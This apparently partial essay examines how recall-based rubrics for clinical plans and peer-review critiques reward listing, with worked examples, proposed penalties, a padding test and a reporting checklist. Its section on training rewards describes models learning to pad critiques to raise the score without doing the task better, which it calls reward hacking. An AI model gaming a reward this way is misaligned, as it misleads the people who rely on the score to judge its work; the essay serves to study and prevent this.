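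The most quoted result in Brodeur and colleagues' study comes from five cases about how to manage a patient's care. On these, o1-preview had a median score of 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using conventional resources. The main complaint about this result, made by the newsletter writer allenlimd (2026) in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, is that the rubric rewards listing. One question offers 19 points across 22 items for investigating unexplained weight loss. An abdominal CT scan earns one point, the same as asking whether the patient can afford food, and unnecessary tests lose no points.

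One example in the post is a plan with more than 30 tests for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. The plan included a bone marrow biopsy and four specialist consultations, and still scored 1, meaning "helpful".

However, the original preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), shows that this plan's point came from a separate experiment, not from the additive rubric. Two physicians compared each plan with the tests used in the real case and gave the whole plan 0, 1 or 2. A score of 1 was also a poor result, since 87.5% of o1-preview's plans got a 2. The example does show a related flaw, because a plan gets a 1 if it would have been helpful or would have led to the diagnosis by another test, no matter how many pointless tests it includes.

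The additive rubric comes from an earlier trial, in which 92 physicians worked on the same five cases with or without GPT-4. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) write that a higher score means a more comprehensive answer and that no score marks the threshold for high-quality care. They also acknowledge that the GPT-4 group may have scored better "merely through verbosity alone".

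The published version, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), measures how scores varied with length. Each additional 100 characters was associated with about 0.3 more points out of 100. Adjusting for length reduced the GPT-4 group's lead from 6.5 points to 3.7, so length may account for about two-fifths of the lead, though this adjustment doesn't separate padding from useful detail.

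At the same rate, gaining 55 points would take about 18,000 extra characters, or roughly 3,000 words. Length therefore probably doesn't explain all of o1-preview's lead over the physicians, though a model that systematically lists tests may gain more points per character than a physician does. GPT-4 on its own scored only 42% on these cases, so o1-preview's higher score must come from more knowledge, more listing or both.

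The researchers defend the rubric by pointing out that it limits the points for each question. The trial's supplement includes a case about an irregular heartbeat after gallbladder surgery. One item gives up to two points for naming a heart ultrasound, an electrolyte check, or a search for other triggers, and naming all three earns no more than naming two. Limits like this reduce the reward for long lists, but wrong answers still lose no points.

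The model's lead was smaller in tasks that limited the length of the list. In a test on real emergency patients, each list could have at most five diagnoses. At the first assessment, the newer o1 model's list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it for 67.1% of patients, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. A diagnosis counted anywhere on the list, not only at the top as the newsletter post says. Six other cases required three diagnoses and three next steps, and the model's estimated lead was 20 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 40.9. Six cases are too few to support allenlimd's reading that the advantage was small or absent. The tasks also differ in other ways, so we can't attribute the smaller leads to the limits alone.

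The obvious repair is to subtract something for bad critiques:

- Score = reference points matched − c × invalid critiques

If experts judge validity, the human in the job-training example has one invalid critique and the model has three, so the human leads when c is above 0.5. If every unmatched critique counts as invalid, the human leads even when c is 0.1, but the model loses points for ten sound critiques. A penalty is fair only if someone checks the unmatched critiques first.

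### When the score becomes a training reward

A flawed score does more damage in training than in evaluation. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, and training makes the kinds that score well more likely. If the score is recall, the model will tend to write longer lists of critiques even if it gets no better at finding problems.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had to choose such a score to train models that compare two answers to a question, criticise both and say which is better. The usual reward depends only on the final choice, which a model can guess. On this kind of task, Gemini 2.5 Pro made the right choice with a flawed critique in 26% of cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 34%. Some of these critiques were false, and others were nitpicks that missed the main problem.

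They therefore added a reward for critiques that resemble those written by people. To choose a measure of resemblance, they checked how often each measure agreed with their existing labels of 49 critiques as right or wrong. Recall over all the human criticisms did best, with 93.88% agreement. F1 over the core criticisms, which exclude nitpicks, reached 91.84% with the same judge model, a difference of one critique out of 49.

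They still chose core F1 for training, with a cheaper judge, partly because recall "tends to cause reward hacking", where a model learns to raise the score without doing the task better. The measure that best identifies good critiques in a fixed sample may be a bad training target, because training changes the critiques in response to the score.

Their reward works as follows:

- −1 if the output has the wrong format
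- 0 if the model chooses the wrong answer
- 1 if it chooses the right answer but core F1 is 0.5 or lower
- 1 + λ if it chooses the right answer and core F1 is above 0.5

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the critique counts toward the reward. After about 70 training steps, two small models trained with this reward began to outperform versions trained only on the final choice.

The cut-off at 0.5 limits how much a model can gain from extra critiques, because higher scores earn no more reward. It also means that once the score reaches 0.5, finding a second serious problem earns nothing. If the judge discards nitpicks before calculating F1, they don't lower the score, so a core F1 reward could still produce lists full of trivial remarks. A small penalty per critique would discourage this, but the developers would also need to check that the model isn't dropping priority points to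 avoid the penalty.

### When the experts disagree

Every rule that uses priorities assumes that experts can agree on them, which Kim and colleagues' scientists often did not. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rating*, avoid forcing the reviewers into a single list. They compare the model with each human reviewer separately and keep the best result:

- Max-Recall = the highest share of any one reviewer's points that the model matched

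They reason that a good review should agree closely with at least one expert, and that expecting it to cover everything several experts said is often impractical.

Suppose one expert wrote the three priority points in the job-training example and another wrote the five minor ones. The model matches one of the first expert's three points and four of the second's five, so its Max-Recall is 0.80, based entirely on the second expert's minor points. The human reviewer matches all three of the first expert's points and scores 1.00.

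Max-Recall also rises with the number of reviewers. If a model has a 30% chance of matching any point, its expected recall against one reviewer with five points is 0.30. With four such reviewers, its expected highest recall is 0.51. Very short reviews also raise the score, because matching a reviewer's only point gives a recall of 1. Comparisons are therefore fair only between models tested on the same reviews.

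Max-Recall doesn't penalise length either. On 1,000 papers from machine learning conferences, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest Max-Recall for weaknesses (0.46) but a precision of 0.23. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a lower Max-Recall (0.36), higher precision (0.31) and a slightly higher F1. Li and colleagues attribute the low precision of models like Claude to broader and more detailed critiques, and call it a reasonable trade-off. They may be right, but they would need to check the unmatched weaknesses to confirm it. They also left out papers whose reviewers gave very different ratings, so the results don't show how Max-Recall performs when experts disagree most.

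A simple alternative is to weight each point by the share of experts who call it a priority. Another is to calculate the score separately with each expert's labels and see whether the ranking changes. When Voorhees did this with two assessors, the best system scored 0.69 with one and 0.76 with the other, but the eight systems ranked in the same order except for two that were nearly tied. If the ranking changes, the result depends on whose priorities the evaluator used, and the study should report that.

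### A padding test

Evaluators can test any of these rules by padding a review. They take a finished review, add a dozen generic critiques that someone could write without reading the paper, such as "the sample could be larger", and check that the same judge does not give it a higher score.

If the judge wrongly matches 3.2% of pairs, as Kim and colleagues' judge did, and its errors are independent, the padding would raise the human's plain recall in the job-training example from 0.50 to about 0.66 and weighted recall from 0.71 to 0.81. It would lower F1 from 0.57 to 0.41. Recall at six would stay the same because the padding comes later in the list.

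Generic critiques are sometimes right, so a rise in the score doesn't always mean the judge made a mistake. A second version, like Liang and colleagues' swap test, uses specific critiques from a review of another paper. If these raise the score, the judge is too lenient. If only the generic ones raise it, the reference list probably contains vague points that almost any review would match. A third version adds a reworded copy of every critique to check whether the evaluator's software detects duplicates. None of the three shows whether the judge confuses different criticisms of the same table.

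### What to report

Small differences between scores can also be unreliable. Voorhees reports that with 50 questions, two systems in the 2003 TREC test had to differ by 0.1 for 95% confidence that the difference was real, and few did. In 2004, some groups submitted the same answers twice, and the average scores for identical answers differed by up to 0.012.

A study that claims one reviewer covers more than another should report:

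- the average number of critiques per text, before and after merging duplicates, and any limit in the instructions
- recall for the full list and at a budget chosen in advance, and who ranked the critiques
- recall of the priority points on its own, who chose them and how often the experts agreed
- how many unmatched critiques an expert checked, how many were valid, and whether the expert knew who wrote them
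- how often the judge accepts false matches, and how much the score changes in the padding test
- a margin of error for the difference between the reviewers, calculated across texts
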